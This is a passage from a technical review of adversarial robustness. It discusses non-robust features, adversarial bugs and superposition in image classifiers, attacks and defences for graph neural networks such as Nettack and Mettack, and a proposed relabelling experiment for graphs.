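In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They chose a target class for each training image and used PGD to find a small change, of length at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that made an ordinary network predict that class. They then relabelled the altered image with the target class, so a photograph that still plainly showed a cat might now have the label "deer". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

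The targets were random in one version, while in the other each target was the class listed after the image's original one, so cats were assigned "deer" and deer were assigned "dog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on photographs from nine groups of classes in ImageNet, a much larger collection.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
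| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The test photographs are unmodified, so the network must have learned something that also occurs in normal images. In the next-class version, a network that learned from the visible content would call cats "deer" and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must come from the small changes, since the training images labelled "deer" share nothing else with real deer. If the changes exploited only quirks in the first network's weights, learning them would not help the new network recognise an ordinary photograph of a deer.

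The version with random targets is weaker evidence, because the new labels can still correlate slightly with robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Among images relabelled "cat", the feature is 1.1 for cats and $-0.9$ for dogs, which averages to 0.1. Among those relabelled "dog", it is 0.9 for cats and $-1.1$ for dogs, which averages to $-0.1$. A network can learn the right association from this difference.

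Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets but only 6.8% with next-class targets, which is worse than guessing. Leakage therefore explains part of the 63.3% but apparently none of the 43.7%.

The next-class result varies with the set-up. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4%. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, limited how much each pixel could change, rather than the perturbation's total length, and got 23.7%. That network gave the shifted label on 40.4% of test images, so it learned more from what the pictures visibly showed than from the perturbations, though it learned something from both.

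### Transferability and other ways of training

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a faint pattern predicts "deer" in the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn it, and an attack that adds the pattern will fool all of them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. This result fits the explanation, though five architectures are a small sample.

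Li, Wang and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features are useful more broadly. They trained networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

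On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every method. Non-robust features worked well with ordinary labelled training but fell as low as 31% with other methods. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, not real features of the images.

This result counts against the idea that classifiers have found meaningful structure that people overlook. It is weaker evidence against the explanation of adversarial examples, which only requires the features to help a network predict labels. A method that never uses labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern just because the pattern predicts a label.

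The same study found that adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. This supports the link between transferability and learned features, since networks that learn different features shouldn't share many adversarial examples.

### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial examples don't seem to use features of the data at all. Nakkiran modified PGD to search for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained from different random starting weights. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, these examples fooled the targeted network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples transferred 52.1% of the time.

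When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with these examples, the new network gave the correct label on only 2.5% of the test photographs and the shifted label on 75.9%. It had learned from the visible content rather than the perturbations, so the perturbations contained almost nothing useful for classifying normal images.

Nakkiran also built a dataset without any faint predictive pattern. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, its predictions changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the label noise.

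Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that non-robust features cause all adversarial examples. Nakkiran also objected to their definition. For any robust feature, one can construct another that has the same value on every real image but a different value on slightly altered copies. This constructed feature is useful and non-robust, so every dataset with a robust feature also has non-robust ones. The definition is informative only together with evidence about which features networks learn, and the relabelling experiment provides some.

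Crawford and colleagues call attacks that don't manipulate features of the data "adversarial bugs" and measured how common they are. For each successful attack on a network, they gave the original and altered images to four other networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. They measured how far the average output moved and divided this by the usual difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the change looks like a real change of class to the other networks, and a score near 0 indicates a bug. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1:

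| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

Bugs dominate when the attacker can make only tiny changes, and they nearly disappear once the attacker can make changes large enough to manipulate features. Bugs are also easily undone by small image transformations. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of examples designed not to transfer returned to the correct label, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label.

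Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs but did not make the features harder to manipulate. The average change needed to manipulate features was 0.013 per pixel with either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, and 0.051 with adversarial training. This is good evidence that the bugs and the manipulable features are separate weaknesses, since sharpness-aware training reduced only the first.

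### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is a network's storing of more features than it has dimensions. A layer with $m$ neurons has $m$ dimensions, and each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in that space. When the features have strengths $a_i$, the layer's activations are $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. Projecting $h$ onto a feature's direction gives a reading of its strength:

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,v_j^\top v_i$$

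The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ such directions.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which makes $v_j^\top v_i=-0.5$ for every pair. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero:

| True strengths | Readings | After the ReLU |
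|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly, but it halves both readings when two features are active and loses all three when three are active. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. The last row shows an attack on the first row that changes no feature by more than 0.1. The first reading falls by 0.2 because the changes to the other two features also lower it. With three dimensions, it would have fallen by only 0.1.

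The effect grows as a layer represents more features per dimension. If $k$ features are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, an attacker who can change the features by a fixed Euclidean distance can move a reading $\sqrt{k/m}$ times as far as without interference. This factor is 1.2 for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 for 100 features in 20. If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, the factor in the second case can be as high as 21. Many small effects add up, as in the linear explanation, but here they come from features instead of pixels.

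### Testing the superposition explanation

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report a link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them:

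$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

The attacker changes the input by up to 10% of its average length to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through sparsity, training 30 networks and varying the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.1. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

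They also intervened in the other direction, using adversarial training to make the networks more robust. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison the average interference between features was about half as large. Some were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

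The evidence from real networks is indirect, because nobody knows the true features of a ResNet18 or can set its level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few active features, which should be harder when many features overlap. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of an ordinary one, which suggests that the robust networks had less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as normal images in the last stage of the network. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show that reducing superposition would make a ResNet18 more robust.

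In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They estimated how many neurons a layer would need to store its features without interference, again using sparse autoencoders. On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised this number up to twofold. On ten-class tasks, it could lower the number by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them.

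The reduction that Gorton and Lewis found may therefore depend on the task, since their ResNet18s had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The finding also shows that greater robustness doesn't always mean fewer features. It may not rule out a role for interference, because a layer with spare neurons can gain features without making them overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, tested the mechanism more directly. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after every attack and count only true adversarial examples. A linear network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores each class $c$ with a vector $w_c$.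 The best attack from class $j$ towards class $k$ follows the direction

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

The predicted attack direction depends on how the class vectors overlap. The attacks that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this direction for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

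Superposition was therefore enough to create adversarial examples in this task, though not in every arrangement. In the three-feature example, symmetry ensures that the strongest feature always has the highest reading, so an attacker can't change which reading is highest without changing which feature is strongest.

The arrangement of features also determined whether attacks transferred. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same and so are the best attacks. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When a correlation pattern linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

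Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the class scores in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They compared each attack's effect on the classes not directly involved with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class vectors. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. When the layer is wide enough for all the classes, interference there explains little of the attacks' shape. That shape could instead come from interference in earlier layers, which this test doesn't measure, or from something other than superposition. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

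### How the two explanations fit together

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) connects the explanations by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. Elimadi used the same kind of network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2) to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

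The design makes this outcome hard to avoid. The attacker's budget was 10% of the input's average length, which depends mostly on the strong features. This is roughly 1, five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attack could easily overwhelm any weak feature. The network also reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, so "weak" is only a stand-in for "non-robust" as Ilyas and colleagues define it. The proposal is plausible, but it needs to be tested on a real classifier.

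Under both explanations, fragility is a side effect of something that helps a network on normal data, either using every predictive pattern or storing as many features as possible. Making a network more robust should therefore worsen its performance on normal data. Under both, adversarial examples transfer because the training data leads separate networks to learn the same features or arrange them in the same way.

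Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature is non-robust because of how it appears in the images. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. On their view, a network with more dimensions should be more robust, but on Ilyas and colleagues' view, a wider network would still gain accuracy from a faint predictive pattern.

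Non-robust features and superposition can each make a network vulnerable without the other. The classifier with a coarse and a faint measurement has two features and two inputs, so its features don't interfere with each other, but a small change to the faint measurement still fools it. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, the uncompressed network withstood every attack, so the data didn't force it to rely on non-robust features, and compression alone made the network vulnerable.

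The explanations also interpret the relabelling experiment differently. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the change that makes a network classify a cat as a deer contains a faint pattern typical of deer. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it contains small amounts of many other useful features, which interfere with how the network detects deer. A new network could learn from these only if its features overlapped in a similar way. This is possible because adversarial examples transfer strongly between networks with similarly arranged features, but Gorton and Lewis did not test it on the relabelled images.

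Superposition also makes adversarial bugs harder to count, because Crawford and colleagues treat transfer as the sign that an attack uses features of the data. In the artificial task with independent inputs, the attacks exploited features that every network had learned, but only 5% transferred, because each network had arranged those features differently. Most of these attacks would count as bugs by that criterion. Some of the bugs in real image classifiers could likewise be attacks on useful features that each network stores differently.

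## Whether graph networks rely on non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict labels on normal data but that a small change can reverse. On a graph, the obvious candidate is agreement between a node and its neighbours. In Cora, for example, most papers cite papers on their own topic, but an attacker can add citations to papers on other topics.

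### Neighbour agreement as a feature

In a graph with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, let $f(v)$ be the average label of node $v$'s neighbours, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. By Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, this feature is useful if the average of $y_v f(v)$ is positive, and robust if that average stays positive under the worst permitted attack.

Suppose that 80% of each node's neighbours share its class, as in Cora, and that the attacker adds edges to nodes of the other class. The average of $y_v f(v)$ is then:

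| False edges per node | Nodes with 4 links | Nodes with 20 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.62 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 0.45 |

For a typical Cora paper, which has four links, neighbour agreement is a non-robust feature if an attacker can change three or more edges, but for a node with 20 links it is still robust to five changes. Robustness also depends on what the attacker can change, so a paper's own words are fully robust against an attacker who can only alter edges.

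A GCN is more fragile than this calculation suggests. In the exhaustive test by Chen and colleagues, adding a single false link changed the predicted class of a Cora paper whose 12 neighbours all shared its class. The link barely changed the paper's agreement with its neighbours, since 12 of the 13 still shared its class.

The likely reason is that a GCN adds up the evidence in the words of neighbouring papers instead of counting those papers' labels, so one paper with very strong evidence can outweigh many others. This sum predicts labels for the same reason that neighbour agreement does, but it is easier to reverse.

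### Attacks that make a graph more heterophilous

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* that, under their assumptions, changing one edge of a homophilous graph can raise the attacker's loss only if it makes the graph more heterophilous.

Their network is a linear GNN with two layers, each of which takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours. With $K$ classes, the features of node $v$ are

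$$x_v = p\,e_{y_v} + \frac{1-p}{K}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $e_{y_v}$ has a 1 in the position of the node's class and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A fraction $h$ of each node's neighbours share its class, and the rest divide evenly among the other classes. All nodes near the training nodes have $d$ links, and the trained weights fit the training labels perfectly. The attacker adds or removes one edge between the target and another node, which has $d_a$ links and which the network classifies correctly. The proof ignores the edge's effect on the averaging weights.

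A new neighbour brings in its own features and, through the second layer, those of its neighbours. If it belongs to the target's class, the target's margin changes by a positive multiple of

$$(K-1)(d+d_a+2) + (hK-1)\,d_a(d+1)$$

The first term comes from the new neighbour's own features and the second from its neighbours' features. If the new neighbour belongs to another class, the change has the opposite sign. When $h\ge 1/K$, neither term is negative, so the attacker gains only by adding an edge to a node in another class or removing one within the target's class.

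The theorem concerns the loss, so it doesn't guarantee that altering one edge will change the prediction. Zhu and colleagues also note that some changes increase heterophily without doing damage.

The assumptions create a problem for the non-robust feature explanation. In this setting, each node's own features identify its class without error, so its neighbours add no useful information. The attack works only because the network still averages over the neighbours' features.

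On a heterophilous graph, $h$ can be below $1/K$, which makes the second term negative. A new neighbour of the target's own class then brings in many nodes of other classes, and adding it can hurt the target's classification, but only if both nodes are well connected. With five classes and $h=0.134$, a target with 20 links is vulnerable to a same-class neighbour only if that neighbour has at least 31 links.

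To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues let Nettack change one edge per target on five real graphs. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, every effective change increased heterophily, and all but about one of them added an edge. The other two graphs were FB100, a network of Facebook users with two classes, and Snap, a network of patents with five. Only 50% of the effective edges in FB100 and 65% in Snap joined nodes whose true classes differed. But all the effective edges in both graphs joined nodes that a GCN had placed in different classes before the attack.

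This last result is partly built in, because Nettack uses a GCN to choose edges and so relies on how a GCN classifies each node. But judged by true classes, half of the effective edges on FB100 made the graph more homophilous. They still did damage because the network had misclassified the new neighbour. The attack reverses the agreement between neighbours' predicted classes, which can differ from their true classes.

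### When the edges carry little information

A GCN relies on its edges partly because its architecture gives it no good way to ignore edges that predict nothing. It applies the same weight matrix to a node and its neighbours, and the node degrees fix the proportions in which it mixes them, so it can't ignore the neighbours without also ignoring the node. An image classifier, by contrast, can learn to put almost no weight on a useless pixel.

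Suppose a graph has two equally common classes and random edges, and each node's own feature identifies its class perfectly, as +1 or −1. If a layer gives equal weight to a node and its four neighbours, the average has the correct sign only 69% of the time. With 20 neighbours, this falls to 59%.

Seddik, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness*. They analysed a GCN layer with random, untrained weights on a large graph with two classes. If edges are equally common within and between classes, the labels survive only in their product with a random matrix, which looks like noise. The layer therefore loses the information in the features, however good they are.

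On six real datasets, random changes to the edges could make a trained GCN significantly less accurate than an ordinary neural network that uses only the node features. Adding a matrix of feature similarities to the adjacency matrix recovered much of the lost accuracy. These experiments concern noise in the edges, but they show that a GCN relies on edges whether or not they are useful.

The attacks by Zhu and colleagues point the same way. They picked 60 random targets three times on each graph and let Nettack change as many edges as each target had. They then retrained each network on the altered graph. The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly before and after the attack:

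| Network | Cora | PubMed | FB100 | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, own features only | 64 / 64 | 86 / 86 | 58 / 58 | 30 / 30 |
| GCN | 83 / 18 | 85 / 6 | 56 / 0 | 31 / 2 |
| GAT | 84 / 14 | 83 / 7 | 61 / 1 | 31 / 4 |
| GPR-GNN | 82 / 22 | 86 / 14 | 57 / 3 | 28 / 4 |
| GraphSAGE | 82 / 37 | 84 / 33 | 60 / 34 | 24 / 17 |
| H2GCN | 83 / 39 | 88 / 44 | 61 / 28 | 30 / 13 |
| CPGNN | 82 / 47 | 83 / 60 | 66 / 49 | 29 / 22 |
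| APPNP | 72 / 58 | 87 / 79 | 59 / 37 | 28 / 25 |

The edges in Cora fit the definition of a non-robust feature well. Using them raises accuracy from 64% to 83% on the original graph and lowers it to 18% on the attacked one. PubMed's edges are just as homophilous, but they add nothing to the GCN's accuracy beyond what the words provide, and accuracy still falls to 6% on the attacked graph.

FB100 is the hardest case for the explanation. Only 53% of its edges join nodes of the same class, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so a neighbour's class predicts almost nothing about a node's own. Yet the attack reduced the GCN's accuracy to zero. This evidence is weaker because the average user has 77 links, which let the attacker make many changes, and because CPGNN's 66% accuracy suggests that the edges carry some information that a GCN doesn't use. Still, the GCN was no more accurate than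 the ordinary network before the attack, so it was relying on something that didn't help it. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, changing one edge was often enough to fool a GCN on heterophilous graphs, which also suggests that fragility doesn't require homophily.

### Separating a node from its neighbours

The last five networks in the table keep a node's own representation apart from its neighbours', so training can change the balance between them. Zhu and colleagues studied a simple layer of this kind:

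$$\left((1-\alpha)\bar{A}+\alpha I\right)XW$$

Here $\bar{A}$ averages over the neighbours alone, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the node itself. They proved that on a homophilous graph, raising $\alpha$ above the node's share in a plain average reduces the damage from a harmful edge. With Cora's seven classes and homophily, and four links per node, one false edge cuts the margin by 24% in a plain average, where $\alpha=0.2$, and by 14% when $\alpha=0.5$.

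In the experiments, all five designs were more robust than the GCN on every graph, though GPR-GNN was only slightly so. Much of a GCN's vulnerability therefore comes from how it combines information from a node and its neighbours, which is fixed before training.

But on the attacked version of Cora, all five were still less accurate than the ordinary network that was given only the words. They could have learned to rely mainly on a node's own words, but training on a graph where neighbours are helpful does little to encourage this. The non-robust feature explanation predicts this part of the fragility. APPNP lost the least accuracy under attack but was also about 11 points less accurate than the GCN on the original Cora graph, as expected if robustness means giving up a useful pattern.

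Nettack's edges were chosen to fool a GCN, so another network may withstand them merely because it differs from a GCN. Zhu and colleagues therefore also used randomised smoothing, which doesn't depend on an attack, to calculate how many added edges each network provably withstands. The averages on Cora were 0.17 for the GCN, 0.21 for CPGNN, 0.34 for GraphSAGE, 0.53 for H2GCN, 0.55 for GPR-GNN and 0.95 for APPNP. Separation helped in every case, but CPGNN did far worse than GPR-GNN by this measure after doing far better against Nettack, so some of CPGNN's apparent robustness may have come from edges that transferred badly.

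### What false edges look like

An adversarial change to an image is hard to tell from noise, but false edges in a graph are often easy to spot, at least when the attacker isn't trying to hide them. Wu, Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of two papers by the Jaccard index, the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. In one example, Nettack removed a link between the target paper and one with a similarity of 0.113, and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

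They then deleted every edge between papers with no words in common and retrained the GCN. On the original Cora-ML graph, accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.7%. They also tested this filter against four attacks on 40 targets each in Cora-ML and Citeseer. At most 5% of the targets were still classified correctly without the filter, compared with between 60% and 82.5% with it.

A smaller experiment suggests that a network can learn to detect false edges if its design allows it. Wu, Wang and colleagues took one Cora-ML paper that Nettack had caused a GCN to misclassify with 99.8% confidence. When they made the edge weights trainable, the network gave low weights to most of the edges between dissimilar papers and classified the paper correctly with 91.2% confidence. The attacked graph therefore still contained enough information for the right answer, but the standard GCN could not use it.

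False edges also change properties of the whole graph. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, attacked Cora with Mettack, changing a number of edges equal to 25% of the graph's total. The attack raised the rank of the adjacency matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows, from 2,192 to 2,321. It lowered the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other, from 0.238 to 0.194.

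A higher rank doesn't by itself show that someone attacked the graph. If 99 papers cite only the same survey, their rows are identical, and the whole group has rank 2. One extra link between any two of those papers raises the rank to 4, whether an attacker added it or it arose by chance.

Singular values measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up a matrix, and the largest ones usually reflect big communities. Jin and colleagues describe earlier work which found that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values, and that keeping only the ten largest is an effective defence against it. The attack therefore seems to do its damage in the fine detail of the graph.

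The detail that a low-rank approximation removes from a graph also helps to predict labels. In tests by Jin and colleagues, replacing the original Cora graph's adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.1% to 78.0%. Because the removed detail is also easy to manipulate, it fits the definition of a non-robust feature. This is the closest graph counterpart to Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with filtered images, though an imperfect one, because they filtered only the training images, while this defence also filters the graph that the network uses for its predictions.

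Zhu and colleagues combined the low-rank filter with GraphSAGE. On Cora under Nettack, this network classified 72% of targets correctly, about seven percentage points more than the ordinary network. Neighbours can therefore remain useful on an attacked graph if a network uses the graph's broad structure and keeps the node's own words separate from those of its neighbours.

The low-rank filter works less well against Mettack. With the largest attack budget, Jin and colleagues found that a GCN's accuracy on Cora was 38% without a defence, 46% with the low-rank filter and 65% with the similarity filter. On Citeseer the figures were 44%, 45% and 73%. Dissimilarity is evidently a more general sign of these attacks than rank. Neither sign is permanent, since the adaptive attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues used neighbours more similar to the target.

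### Attacks as a change in the data

False edges look unusual, so an attack may succeed because it moves the graph away from the network's training data. The network would then fail because it has learned nothing about such edges, not because it relies on non-robust features, which are patterns in the normal data.

In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that attacks make a graph more irregular, so a network trained only on regular graphs isn't robust to them. To test this, they generated artificial graphs with communities and varied the share of links that run between communities from 0% to 10%. They report that a GCN was usually most robust at 6%, and conclude that moderate irregularity helps.

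The figures are too erratic to support this. With four changes per target, Nettack left accuracy at 10% when the share was 4% and at 93% when it was 6%. At the 6% share, accuracy rose from 61% after two changes to 93% after four. Extra changes should not raise accuracy, so something other than irregularity must have affected the results.

They also added adversarial examples to the training data of real graphs. On PubMed, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.3% with 6% adversarial examples, then fell to 67.3% with 10%. On Cora, the best gain was half a percentage point. The gains fit the idea that variety in the training data helps, but they are small. Adversarial training could also work by making a network rely less on fragile patterns.

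The two accounts are compatible for a GCN. A link between a neural-network paper and a theory paper that share no words is rare in normal data, but it affects the prediction through a pattern the network learned from normal data.

### Transferability between graph networks

Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because separate networks learn the same non-robust features from the same data. A simpler possible explanation for graph networks is that they all combine neighbours in similar ways. In 2020, Jin and colleagues listed the transferability of graph adversarial examples among the questions that few researchers had studied.

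Wu, Cui and colleagues measured it by comparing a borrowed attack with one designed for the victim:

$$\text{ATR}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}$$

The rate is the relative difference between the victim's accuracy under an attack computed on another network and its accuracy under an attack computed on the victim itself. If these accuracies are 66% and 60%, the rate is 0.1. A negative rate means the attack computed on the other network lowered accuracy more. In the experiments, Mettack changed 5% of the edges, and each victim was retrained on the altered graph.

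Attacks computed on GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, transferred best, and those computed on the other networks mostly transferred poorly. GCN was easy to fool with transferred attacks, while GAT and APPNP were the hardest to fool.

They then compared GCNs with two, three and four layers. Attacks computed on shallower networks transferred better to deeper ones than the other way round. An attack computed on a two-layer GCN even did more damage to a four-layer GCN than an attack computed on the four-layer GCN itself. Wu, Cui and colleagues describe this as transfer from smaller to larger capacity, but they varied only the depth, so they did not test whether the same holds for wider networks.

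Aggregation could explain the asymmetry. A four-layer GCN uses everything within four steps of a node and a two-layer GCN uses everything within two, so a false edge close to the target can affect both. An attack computed on the four-layer network can also exploit edges three or four steps away, which a two-layer GCN never uses. This doesn't explain why the attack computed on the two-layer network did more damage to the four-layer network than the attack computed on the four-layer network itself. Mettack probably produced a weak attack on the four-layer network because it has to compute gradients through the whole training process, which is harder for a deep network.

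Other results bear on whether shared features or shared aggregation matters more for transfer. Nettack's edges fooled DeepWalk, which has no aggregation layers and ignores node features, so shared aggregation can't be necessary. DeepWalk and a GCN both rely on linked nodes having the same class. However, the attacks that Li, Xie and colleagues computed on SGC, a linear GCN, fooled a GCN more often than they fooled GraphSAGE. The networks had all learned from the same graph, so the difference must come from their design, and the GCN combines neighbours in nearly the same way as SGC.

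One result seems to contradict this. Wu, Cui and colleagues report that after Nettack made two changes per target on PubMed, SGC was 75% accurate and a GCN only 28%, although the two networks aggregate in the same way. Of the eight networks they tested, three scored between 28% and 30% and five between 74% and 78%. No difference in design matches this split, so an error in the set-up is a real possibility.

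Transfer is also less surprising on graphs than on images. Two image classifiers could easily respond differently to a faint pattern of pixel changes, so it is surprising when both predict the same wrong class. If an attacker doubles the number of a paper's links and all the new ones lead to papers on another topic, any method that uses neighbours will probably fail. In a poisoning attack, the victim models also train on the same altered graph. Either effect can make an attack transfer even if the networks have not learned the same non-robust features.

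A cleaner test would use evasion attacks that change a single edge. Researchers could train some networks with the same aggregation on different halves of the input features, and others with different aggregation on the same input features. Aggregation would be the better explanation if attacks transferred mainly between networks with the same aggregation, and learned features would be the better explanation if they transferred mainly between networks trained on the same input features.

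### A relabelling experiment for graphs

The best evidence for non-robust features in images comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network on altered images that carried the attacker's labels. No one appears to have published a version of this experiment for graphs.

Graph classification is well suited to testing whether GNNs rely on non-robust features, because each graph is a separate example. Researchers would train a GNN on labelled graphs, such as molecules, then change a few edges in each training graph until the network predicted the next class in the list. They would label the altered graph with that class, train a new network only on these graphs, and test it on unaltered graphs with correct labels. With two classes, this reverses every training label, so a network that learned from the unaltered part of each graph would get nearly every test graph wrong.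 Accuracy well above 50% would therefore have to come from the changed edges.

The experiment would need two controls. In the first, the researchers would make the same number of random changes and assign the same labels, which should give accuracy far below 50%. The second would check for leakage from robust features, as Goh did for images. If one class of graphs tends to have many more edges than the other, an attack that adds edges shifts a robust property slightly toward the assigned class, and a new network could learn from that. A simple classifier that uses only the number of edges and similar totals would measure this leakage.

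Another difficulty is that graph structure is discrete. In a molecule with 20 bonds, one bond is 5% of the structure, so even the smallest change may be too large to count as a faint pattern.

In node classification, the training examples overlap. An edge that makes paper 1 look like a theory paper also alters the neighbourhood of the paper at its other end, which may need to look like a different class. Cora's largest connected component has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, so adding one false edge for every paper would also increase the number of edges by about half, and no paper would keep anything like its normal neighbourhood.

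One remedy is to copy the region within two steps of each training node and treat it as a separate graph. If the copy also keeps the outermost nodes' original degrees, a two-layer GCN makes the same prediction for the training node as it does on the full graph. Each copy could then have its own changes and label.

The result would still be harder to interpret than for images. Suppose the target labels are random, and the attacker makes a paper look like theory by linking it to a theory paper. The new neighbour's words would predict the new label, just as they would predict the topic of an unaltered paper. A new network would almost certainly learn from them, but this would only confirm that theory papers have theory papers as neighbours. A more informative experiment would forbid links to the target class, so the attacker would have to delete links or add links to other classes. If a new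 network could still learn from those changes, it would have found a predictive pattern other than neighbours sharing a class.

### Superposition in graph networks

Compression and aggregation also favor storing features in superposition in GNNs. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, each network compressed Cora's 1,433 word features into 64 hidden units, and aggregation mixes the words of several papers into the same units. But the task only requires separating seven topics, which doesn't depend on keeping every word distinct, and 64 dimensions are more than enough for seven topics.

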